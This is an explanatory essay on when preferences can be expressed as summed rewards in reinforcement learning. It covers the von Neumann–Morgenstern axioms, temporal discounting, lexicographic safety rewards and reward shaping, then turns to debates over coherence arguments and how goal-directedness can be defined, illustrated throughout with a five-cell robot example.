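One can start from the owner's preferences, rather than trying out goal languages, and ask when those preferences amount to maximizing a sum of rewards. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved a simpler problem by finding four conditions under which preferences between gambles amount to maximizing the average of some number. Reinforcement learning needs a fifth condition because it builds up that number from rewards, one step at a time.

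### Four conditions on preferences

An outcome is the record of a finished run, and a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≿ B means the owner likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means the owner likes A more, and A ~ B means the owner is indifferent between them.

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Given a run that makes five clips and a run that makes none but stays between cells 2 and 4, the owner must either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

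Transitivity means that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. An owner violates it by preferring a fast run to a quiet one, a quiet run to a cheap one, and a cheap run to a fast one. None of the three runs is then best for that owner.

Independence is the condition that A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a power cut has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the robot at the start, whatever its policy. An owner who prefers five clips to three must still prefer the five-clip policy despite this risk.

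Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. If A is five clips, B is three and C is none, then some gamble that gives five clips with probability p, and otherwise none, must be exactly as good as three for certain. That probability is 60 per cent for an owner who values every clip equally and higher for a cautious owner.

These break-even chances define the utilities. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the owner is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary,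 so au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b.

### A fifth condition for summing rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, applies this to an agent that receives observations and chooses actions. The outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The goal is a preference relation over lotteries of histories. It is defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which histories can happen.

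Two assumptions connect these preferences to policies. First, the owner weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over histories is always at least as good as the other's. Second, a reward expresses the goal if its expected sums rank policies in the same way, again from some step onwards. This second assumption covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end. Abel and Ho call the first assumption natural but only one choice among several, and it can leave policies unranked even when the owner can compare all histories. Suppose that, from step 2 onwards, one robot's clip production repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1, while another's repeats 0, 1, 1, 0. If the owner compares histories by their total clips, the robots keep overtaking each other, so neither policy is weakly preferred to the other.

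The four conditions already give a reward of a sort. The reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But working it out may require a memory of the entire history. A Markov reward needs a further condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write x for a single step and x·A for the lottery A with x placed in front of every history. For each x there must be a discount γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

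[1/(1 + γ)] (x·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)] B ~ [1/(1 + γ)] (x·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)] A.

Putting x in front shrinks the difference in value between A and B by the factor γ, whatever A and B are. Suppose run A is worth 5, run B is worth 1, and x is an idle step with a discount of 0.9. The left lottery gives a delayed A with probability 10/19 and a prompt B with probability 9/19. The right lottery gives a delayed B with probability 10/19 and a prompt A with probability 9/19. Both are worth 54/19, or about 2.84, so the owner should be indifferent between them.

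Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents them. The proof is short:

1. The first four conditions give a utility function u. Choose the version in which the empty history has a utility of 0.
2. Define the reward for a step as the utility of the history that consists of that step alone: r(x) = u(x).
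3. Apply the fifth condition with A as any history h and B as the empty history. Taking expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(x) gives u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h).
4. Apply this equation again to h, then to what remains of h, and so on. The utility of the whole history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

For the converse, the equation in step 3 gives u(x·A) − γ(x)u(A) = r(x) for every A. The left side therefore has the same value for A and B, and rearranging that equality gives the fifth condition. A version of the proof also exists in the proof checker Lean.

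Here the preferences determine the discount. Doing step x twice has utility u(x·x) = r(x) + γ(x)r(x), so γ(x) = u(x·x)/u(x) − 1 whenever r(x) is not zero. If two clips in a row are worth 1.9 times as much as one, the discount is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this in an algorithm that builds the reward from comparisons of one-step and two-step histories.

The preferences for the robot with the coloured lights fail the fifth condition. Under that condition, adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse which is better. Here the earlier step does reverse it, because red in cell 5 is better than green if the robot has just shown green in cell 4, and worse if it has just shown red.

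### Discounts that vary and discounts above 1

Earlier work reached similar results from different starting points. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds a condition called memorylessness to the first four. Under this condition, placing the same past in front of two lotteries never changes which is better, though it may change by how much. The utility of a run then has the form r(x) + m(x)u(h), where the multiplier m(x) can be any positive number.

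A multiplier above 1 can make sense. Suppose each visit to cell 2 doubles the price of all later clips. Past visits change how much the later clips are worth but not which future is better, so the preferences are memoryless, with m = 2 for that step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, called additivity, to get an ordinary undiscounted sum, with m = 1 everywhere. Bowling and colleagues showed that, given the first four conditions, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount may exceed 1, and to additivity if the discount is exactly 1.

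Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that runs are the wrong thing to compare. If an agent passes close to a hazard and escapes, we can't tell from that run what it would have done in the hazard, so it is unclear whether to judge the run by what happened or by what could have happened. He therefore defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. He requires versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and also that actions the agent never gets to take make no difference, that plans made before an action agree with preferences after it, and that the distant future matters less and less. Preferences that meet these conditions can again be expressed with a reward and a multiplier on the future, and the multiplier can exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run.

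Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but not climb. Walking forever on the high, middle and low paths has utilities of 50, 0 and 100, and routes with jumps have their own utilities. With three states and a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give the high path −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high one. Pitis proves that no other fixed discount below 1 works either.

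He also proves that, for any fixed discount, some reward has the same best policy as the original preferences and gives that policy the same value. But the cliff example shows that this is not enough for an agent that falls short of the best policy, because the reward may rank the options it actually has backwards.

### Safety first, then clips

Suppose cell 1 is now a stairwell, and the owner cares about clips only when two policies are equally likely to keep the robot out of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this attitude as a condition called Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery.

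A preference for avoiding any risk of a fall, however many clips are on offer, violates continuity. Let A be eight clips, B two clips and C a fall, so that A ≻ B ≻ C. Continuity requires some probability p at which the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. If p is below 1, the gamble carries some risk of a fall and is worse than B. If p is 1, it gives eight clips for certain and is better than B. No value of p makes the two equally good, so no single-number reward can represent the preference.

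Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that expected utility still works without continuity if the other three conditions hold, but each utility becomes a list of numbers. We compare these lists like words in a dictionary, using later entries only to break ties in earlier ones. Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough for Safety First if continuity still holds among safe outcomes. A safe outcome with ordinary utility v gets (0, v), and a fall gets (−1, 0).

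A policy that makes eight clips but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall then scores (−0.001, 7.992). A policy that makes two clips with no risk scores (0, 2) and ranks higher because its first number is larger.

With memorylessness added, the pair can be built up step by step. If the rest of the run has utility (u₁, u₂), then a non-final step with reward r and multiplier γ in front of it gives

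(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that no fall comes later. All falls are equally bad, however many clips were made before them, so a clip made now counts as 0.9 of a clip if there is a 10 per cent chance of a fall afterwards.

Dictionary-ordered rewards keep some good properties of ordinary rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem with such rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every starting state. However, their proof assumes a discount below 1 for every number in the list, and Safety First uses a discount of exactly 1 for the first number. Discounting that number slightly would meet the assumption, but a late fall would then count as less bad than an early one.

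### Limits on risk and a dislike of variance

A limit on risk causes a different problem from a strict priority. Suppose the owner wants as many clips as possible, with at most a 1 per cent chance of a fall. Let A be two clips for certain, B five clips on average with a 2 per cent chance of a fall, and C a safe run with no clips. The owner prefers A to B, since B breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides between A and C, or between B and C. The mixture with B has an acceptable 1 per cent chance of a fall and averages 2.5 clips, against 1 for the mixture with A. The owner now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which the limit also violates continuity. Problems with such limits may have no single stationary policy that is best from every start, and may require random actions. Shakerinava and colleagues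 attribute both results to these violations.

Disliking variance also violates independence. Suppose the owner scores a lottery by its average number of clips minus the variance. Let A be four clips for certain, B a fair gamble between three and seven clips, and C ten clips for certain.

| Lottery | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Half A, half C | 7 | 9 | −2 |
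| Half B, half C | 7.5 | 8.25 | −0.75 |

The owner prefers A to B, but prefers B to A once each is mixed equally with C. A mixture's variance increases with the distance between the averages of its parts, and A's average of four is further from C's ten than B's five is. How much A adds to the variance therefore depends on what it is mixed with.

Some kinds of caution don't have this defect. For example, scoring each run by the square root of its output and averaging the scores satisfies all four original conditions and fails only the fifth.

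Bowling and colleagues also discuss variance, but attribute the problem to the fifth condition. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. With a heavy enough penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first result, so that the total is always 1. The agent must remember the first result to do this, and they point out that adding it to the state solves the problem. This works if the aim is for the best policy to rank first, but it does not let a reward reproduce the owner's whole ranking, because the variance score is still not an average over runs when the agent acts at random.

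### Reducing the history to a smaller state

The usual remedy for a violation of the fifth condition is to include more of the past in the state. Pitis merged histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences over future policies, but noted that this could leave infinitely many classes even with finitely many states. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, determines exactly how much of the past is needed in problems with a fixed last period, for a wider range of preferences than expected sums.

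Haskell's preferences are recursive, meaning that the value of a plan today depends on what the decision maker consumes today and on the plan's possible values tomorrow. One function turns tomorrow's possible values into a single equivalent value, and a second combines that value with today's consumption. An ordinary discounted reward uses the average as the first function and a discounted sum as the second. Other functions let patience and caution vary separately. For example, the first function could average the square roots of tomorrow's possible values and square the result, so that an equal chance of 0 or 10 is worth 2.5.

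Such preferences can depend on when the owner learns the outcome. Suppose the owner gets one clip tomorrow and, with equal probability, either none or ten the day after, with no discounting. If the owner learns tomorrow which it will be, tomorrow's value is 1 or 11, and the plan is worth about 4.66 today. If the owner learns only on the last day, tomorrow's value is 1 + 2.5, and the plan is worth 3.5 today. The expected sum is 6 in both cases.

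Haskell merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

- they end in the same physical state;
- every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other;
- they still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

Without the third condition, two histories could seem equal now only because a difference in one possible future cancels a difference in another. *States as goal-directed concepts* also groups histories by how good they are, but its groups may not contain enough information to choose the next action. The third condition prevents this. Haskell proves that the merged histories work as states for evaluating plans recursively. They are also the coarsest such states, since any other summary that keeps the physical state and supports the recursion must draw at least the same distinctions. If the available choices depend only on the merged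 state, and some technical conditions hold, some policy based on that state is as good as any policy based on the full history.

In Haskell's model the choices do not affect the physical state, much as the conveyor moves the robot whatever light it shows. If the owner wants as many colour changes as possible from now on, only the cell and the last colour matter. After 20 steps, the roughly one million possible colour sequences reduce to two states per cell. This reduction depends on the goal, and the theorem does not guarantee that the smallest sufficient state is small. If the owner wants exactly equal numbers of red and green steps, the number of states grows with the length of the run, for the same reason that no reward machine could compare time in cells 1 and 5.

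### When two rewards express the same goal

If a goal is a preference relation, two rewards express the same goal when they produce the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the preferences, because it multiplies every expected return by that number.

Adding a constant to every reward is guaranteed to preserve the order of preference only if all runs have the same length. If a robot runs for ever with discount factor γ, adding c to every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, so the order stays the same. The order can change if the run ends when the robot reaches cell 5, where it gets a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, going straight there from cell 3 has a return of 0.81, and idling for ever has a return of 0. Adding 1 to every step, including the last, raises these returns to 3.52 and 10, so idling becomes better. In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues,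 utilities of histories are unique up to a positive factor and an added constant, but rewards are unique up to a positive factor alone, because the preferences compare histories of every length.

Potential-based shaping, the safe way to add bonuses for progress, changes individual rewards much more. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), and replace the reward r for a move from s to s′ by

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

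Over the first n steps of a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and the last remain. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term approaches 0 as the run continues. The return then changes by −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the policy. If the run can end, the final potential must be 0. Otherwise, the designer has added a reward that depends on where or when the run ends.

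Adding a constant c to the reward at each step is a special case of shaping in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). A run that ends therefore finishes with a potential other than 0, which is why adding the constant led to the wrong behaviour in the robot that had to reach cell 5.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider preferences that depend only on where a run starts and ends, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics, where the manner of the performance matters. They prove that, without discounting, the utility of such a run is φ(end) − φ(start) for some potential function φ of the state. The difference in potentials is then the entire goal. In a discounted task that never ends, however, a reward made up only of shaping terms gives every policy the same return from a given start, so it expresses no goal.

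### Whether the axioms are requirements of rationality

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis as a dogma because the hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Values are incomparable if neither of two options is better and the two are not equally good. They are incommensurable if they can't be measured on a common scale, like safety and clips in the stairwell case.

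The case against completeness is strong. Suppose the owner cannot decide between five clips and five pins. If the owner were indifferent, adding a sixth clip would make them prefer the clips, but often it does not. The owner has no ranking of the two options, and that does not seem irrational. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the difference between indifference and having no preference, and mention that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A designer could keep several rewards and count one policy as better than another only when all the rewards rank it higher. The robot must still act when the rewards disagree, so the designer has to add a rule for choosing, and that rule does not express the owner's preferences.

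Independence has a better defence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh imagine that the coin deciding between C and the other lottery has already landed, but nobody has looked. If it landed on C, the choice between A and B makes no difference. If it did not, the owner gets the lottery they prefer by choosing A, so A is the right choice either way. This argument is persuasive for an owner who cares only about how the run turns out. But an owner who has promised a regulator to keep the total risk below 1 per cent cares about the lottery itself, and the argument gives no reason to break that promise.

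Giving up continuity also has a drawback. Under Safety First, no number of clips justifies even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a fall. In a noisy environment, two policies seldom have exactly the same risk of a fall, so the number of clips would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such priorities suit only objectives that the owner refuses to trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

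Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people regularly violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it, so a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. This distinction helps a designer who can state the goal in advance, but it is less helpful to an observer who has only the behaviour and must decide which parts of it are mistakes.

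Rational preferences can violate the fifth condition. Someone can reasonably want steady output or a varied diet, for example, although in both cases the value of the next step depends on the last one. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's observations differ from the agent's. The designer can record the previous step's output, or run a reward machine, and base the robot's rewards on that record. The condition then applies to the designer's richer histories, and many preferences that failed it before will satisfy it.

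## Exclude goals that would fit any behaviour

Adding memory to the state or scoring whole trajectories allows a definition to include ordinary goals such as steady output, but it also allows trivial goals, which would make a rock as goal-directed as a chess program. A trivial goal fits a system only because almost any behaviour would satisfy it, or because someone inferred it from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

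### A utility function for whatever a system does

The standard construction comes from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, including one that depends on the history. For each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step. No policy can do better, and a policy that acts differently at any step does worse. The system therefore maximizes U, and a U can be constructed the same way for every other policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that presses against the left-hand wall for ever has a return of 10 under its own U.

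The recipe needs a small change for runs that can end. Suppose the policy is to move right, the robot starts in cell 3, and the run ends when it reaches cell 5. Following the policy earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A robot that moves right from cell 3 and left from cell 4 scores only on every second step, but its run never ends, so it earns about 5.3. Scoring whole histories fixes this, with 1 for those the policy can produce and 0 for all others.

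Shah was answering an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had based on conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. An agent that violates them can lose something and gain nothing in return. For example, a traveller who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 to go on to Berkeley and 50 to return to San Francisco ends up where he started, 150 dollars poorer. Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimization removes such waste, so highly optimized agents should look to us like expected utility maximizers. Shah agrees that powerful agents will look that way, but he denies that this makes them goal-directed, because any policy can be described as maximizing expected utility for some utility function.

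The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does constrain preferences, but little of it applies here because most of its conditions concern lotteries. Someone who watches a policy in a world without chance sees only that the system chose one history over the others. Transitivity is the one substantial condition left, and we can satisfy it by ranking the chosen history first.

Shah gives three examples of systems that maximize some utility function without pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose policy assigns a random action to each history. Nobody can exploit these systems. Shah agrees that nobody would build superintelligent versions of them, but that is a fact about what people build and does not follow from the theorem.

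### What a goal language rules out

Calling a system optimal for some goal is informative only if some other systems would not be optimal for any goal. A reward on state-action pairs can make any of the robot's 243 deterministic stationary policies optimal, just as Alice could convey any single policy to Bob. Knowing that the robot maximizes some reward of this kind therefore doesn't rule out any of these policies.

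Rewards of 0 or 1 on states alone are much more restrictive, because there are only 32 of them. Several policies can be equally good under one reward (in cell 5, staying and pushing against the wall have the same effect), so we need a fixed rule for ties. Each reward then determines one policy, which leaves at least 211 of the 243 policies without a goal. If the rule is to prefer staying, then left, then right, exactly 31 policies have a goal, because rewarding no cells and rewarding all five both lead to staying everywhere. Learning that the robot follows one of these 31 policies narrows the possibilities by a factor of nearly eight, or about three bits.

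Increasing a language's expressivity therefore reduces its informative content, because each additional policy it can make optimal is one fewer that it rules out. Shah's utility functions on histories rule out none. But a less expressive language also rules out policies that should count as goal-directed. Moving right from cell 4 and left from cell 5 is a sensible way to make one clip every second step, yet no reward on states makes it better than every alternative. If one of the two cells has the higher reward, staying there is better than shuttling, and if the rewards are equal, staying is just as good. The same reasoning applies to the 99 of the 243 policies that would make the robot shuttle for ever between some pair of neighbouring cells.

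### Limits on what a goal may mention

Restricting goals to states rules out "choose actions that begin with A" as a goal, but an agent that follows this rule can still count as pursuing some other goal. Suppose the robot's moves are labelled "ahead", "back" and "stay", with "ahead" meaning right. An agent that chooses by first letter moves right in every cell, which is optimal for the goal {5}, so under the definition it counts as wanting clips. The mistake would show only if the labels or the machine's position changed.

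With twitching, the restriction goes wrong in the other direction. A robot whose faulty wiring throws it back and forth between cells 4 and 5 produces the same run as one that is keeping its output steady. A language of goals over states excludes both. It also admits "reach any state at all", which is the set of all five cells and which every policy achieves perfectly. (Shimi kept sets of states and proposed correcting for how trivial each one is.)

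Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examines the restriction more generally by comparing two readings of what it means for behaviour over time to be coherent. On the first, the outcomes are states of the world at an instant. Each state has a fixed value, its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there, and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. On the second, the outcomes are complete trajectories of the world. The traveller's round trip is incoherent on the first reading, at least if staying put was an option, but on the second it shows only that the traveller likes trajectories that go in a circle.

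The second reading excludes no behaviour, as Shah had shown, and the first excludes too much. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. You can't tell whether the author has succeeded from the state of the world at any one moment, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. Ngo adds that people who try to keep to moral rules or act virtuously seem to care about both how things happen and how they turn out. He knows of no theorem that requires preferences to be about states.

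Even the first reading excludes nothing if the states are detailed enough. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so the final state differs from the starting one. The robot's states differ in the same way if they record the step number as well as the cell. A designer can then assign 1 to being in cell 3 at step 0, cell 4 at step 1, cell 5 at step 2, cell 4 at step 3 and so on, and 0 to every other state. This is a goal over states, and the same method can single out any other run the robot can make.

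Adding one bit of memory to the state let goals express steady output, and adding a clock lets them express any behaviour. Restricting goals to states therefore rules out behaviour only once we decide how much a state may record. Ngo concludes that the claim about coherence has content only if we sort outcomes by the features humans consider important, but then the theorems no longer support it. He prefers Shah's informal idea of goal-directedness because it is openly subjective. In a later note, he said he was no longer confident in the two definitions but kept the broad conclusion.

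A looser restriction allows goals about the whole trajectory of the environment and leaves out only the system's own actions. It admits visits in a given order, steady output and the long-lived book. But actions can often be inferred from their effects. A robot that was in cell 2 and is now in cell 3 must have moved right. Two different policies have the same effects only if they differ solely in whether the robot stays still or pushes at a wall, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 distinguishable policies. Each is optimal under some reward on pairs of successive cells, so the restriction rules out no pattern of movement. It also excludes people whose goal really is the action, such as a dancer or someone who has resolved never to lie. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well goals predict a policy, lets the user choose what a goal may concern.

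### Goals the system can represent or affect

Ngo later suggested formulating an agent's goals in terms of the concepts the agent has, whether these refer to its own thoughts, moral rules or outcomes in the world. This distinguishes the two robots that shuttle between cells 4 and 5, because one keeps track of its output and the other has a loose wire. It also excludes Shah's U, unless the system somehow has a concept of its own complete table of responses.

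The proposal is less helpful with the letter "A", because an agent that reads the labels and compares their first letters has the concept. Choosing by first letter would therefore seem to count as its goal, contrary to Shah's intuition. An agent could also have the concept of "any state at all". The proposal also replaces much of the difficulty with a new one, since researchers would need to define what a concept is in a trained network and then find the relevant ones.

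The forum writer Hoagy instead requires that the available actions systematically change the expected utility available to the agent, for every utility function in the class under consideration. The robot that wants time in cell 5 can still earn at most 8.1 in cell 3, 9 in cell 4 and 10 in cell 5, so its moves affect how much it can earn. For the goal "reach any state at all", the maximum is 10 in every cell. The same is true of "choose actions that begin with A", because the robot can always choose "ahead" at the next step, and of a twitching goal that rewards any move different from the last one.

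Shah's U fails the condition when it scores each step separately, because the prescribed action is always available and a lapse doesn't reduce the utility available afterwards. It passes when it scores whole histories, because the first departure from the policy permanently reduces the available utility from 1 to 0. Hoagy presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so something else has to exclude the version that scores whole histories. The condition is also too strict, because it excludes some goals that people have. For example, someone who wants each of their statements to be true can always meet that goal with their next statement, whatever they have said before.

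### Short goals and short explanations

Shah's U is as long as the policy it copies, which suggests limiting the length of goals. Length is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the goal. There are 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so they can pick out at most 2ᵏ policies if a fixed rule breaks ties between policies. Eight bits are enough to number all 243 policies of the five-cell robot, but a robot on a line of 1,000 cells has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, which take about 1,585 bits to number. Goals of 100 bits could pick out at most one in 10⁴⁴⁷ of those policies.

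A limit on the length of a goal's description guarantees that goals are informative in large environments. Shah expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple. But the three hard cases, "choose actions that begin with A", "twitch" and "reach any state at all", are all short enough to pass. A description of human well-being, which Shah wanted to count as a goal, may be very long, so the limit could exclude it. A penalty on length is less strict. If each extra bit halves a goal's starting weight, a complicated goal can still end up with the most weight by predicting enough behaviour that simpler goals get wrong.

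The length of a goal matters less than whether assuming the goal shortens the program needed to predict the behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), by a forum writer called Ronny, accepts that everything maximizes some utility function but asks whether this is the best way to model the system. Ronny compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one whose consequences match those of the actual twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Ronny suggests that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models the system as an expected utility maximizer.

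*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that is programmed only to find whatever looks blue and fire a laser at it. Crediting the machine with a goal, then adding exceptions for holograms and other awkward cases, is like overfitting a curve, according to the essay.

Ronny's test handles the hard cases better than a limit on length does. The letter rule is shorter when stated directly than when described as a planner with a utility function. "Reach any state at all" is short, but it predicts no particular move, so it cannot replace a description of the policy. For the agent with random responses, the utility function has to contain the whole table of responses, so including a planner only makes the description longer.

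The test is too strict for simple agents in simple places. "Always move right" is shorter than a goal of making clips plus a planner plus a map of five cells, so even a robot that really plans its way to the machine would fail. The explanation by goals becomes the shorter one when the robot has to cope with many layouts. Suppose a planner takes 400 bits to write, the goal takes 5, both programs are told the layout, and the mechanical program needs a separate 8-bit policy for each one. The explanation by goals is then shorter from the 51st layout onwards. These lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language shifts them by at most a constant, but for a system as small as this robot, the constant can be large enough to determine which explanation is shorter.

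Ronny also gives a second version of the test, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximizer is your most efficient way to predict it. This suits a chess program, because you could in principle work out its next move by hand from its code, but that would be less efficient. Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about it taking over the world. This is a good objection to using the second version to argue that AI is dangerous, but it barely affects the version about the shortest program. Another participant pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, you have to work out much of its behaviour, and by then you could check directly whether it will deceive people.

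### Separating a goal from mistakes

A short explanation may still leave open which goal the system has. A robot that presses against the left-hand wall might want to be there, or it might want clips and believe that the machine is in cell 1. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this ambiguity in general. It describes an agent as a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) equals the agent's actual policy π.

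Even an observer who knows the environment and the policy π completely cannot rule out any reward, because there is a planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

Suppose the robot moves right in every cell except cell 3, where it stays. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well but stalls in cell 3 | 1 for each step in cell 5 | Wants clips and has a fault |
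| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the robot actually makes | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Returns this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Acts by reflex |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the robot actually makes | Seeks what it dislikes, without error |
| The first planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | −1 for each step in cell 5 | Dislikes clips and plans backwards |

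The second pair is Shah's construction again. One might hope that simplicity would favour the first, but Armstrong and Mindermann show why it need not:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short instruction produces the policy: apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Given the policy, other short instructions produce the second, third and fourth pairs.
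3. These three pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair there is, provided that the programming language can express the instructions briefly.

The fifth pair differs from the first only by two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally complex. Watching the robot in more environments doesn't distinguish them, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment.

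Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that, for humans, the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It must include the size of each bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. The claim about complexity is a conjecture with supporting arguments. It is less convincing for the five-cell robot, because the pair "wants clips, stalls in cell 3" is also short. Even so, simplicity would not distinguish that pair from its reversal.

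All five pairs give the same moves, so the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting the robot, but it does matter to someone who wants to help it. Under the first pair, the helper has reason to push the robot out of cell 3, under the second to leave it alone, and under the fifth to keep it away from cell 5. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to such a helper. For any policy the helper follows, some reward consistent with the evidence makes the helper's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

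People nevertheless attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these. An observer who assumes that the robot is usually competent can reject the backwards planner. That assumption may well be right, but the definition has to include it, because the robot's behaviour would look the same if the assumption were wrong.

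### Restrictions that come from training

Yudkowsky replies to Shah that training already excludes the strange utility functions. Reinforcement learning environments usually score policies on later outcomes, so a policy that wastes resources by going round in circles gets a low score. Natural selection acts on organisms in much the same way. Neither process would produce an agent with an overriding preference for histories that contain circular trades.

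This is a good reason to expect systems trained in that way to have preferences about outcomes. It relies on a premise about training, so it is compatible with Shah's logical point. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but treats whether systems become more coherent over time as a separate question. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace argues against Shah that we can still infer a pressure towards goals from these arguments. Such a pressure can exist even if any behaviour is possible, but its strength and direction depend on what the system was like initially and what removes its inconsistencies.

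Wei Dai proposed building the premise about training into the definition of an outcome. Two trajectories count as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish one exact random sequence of twitches from many others, so they all count as the same outcome, and no utility function over outcomes can single one out. Steady output still counts as a distinct outcome if some factory owner would pay for it. The observer then has to know what such processes select for, and cannot learn this from the robot's movements along the line.

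## Define optimization where no agent is marked out

The definitions so far assume that the agent is already separated from its environment. The robot has a policy, the line of cells has transition probabilities, and any goal belongs to the robot. A growing tree has no such division, and neither does a computer memory that changes as its own program runs. One can instead decide whether such a system is optimizing by looking at how the whole system changes over time.

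### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system by four features:

- It is a physically closed system, so it contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever this acts on.
- It tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations, where a configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts.
- It does this from anywhere in a larger set of configurations, called the basin of attraction.
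- It keeps moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

When people build a house, the closed system is a sealed chamber that holds the builders, their food, a power source, the materials and a blueprint. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. The same analysis works for systems with no builder.

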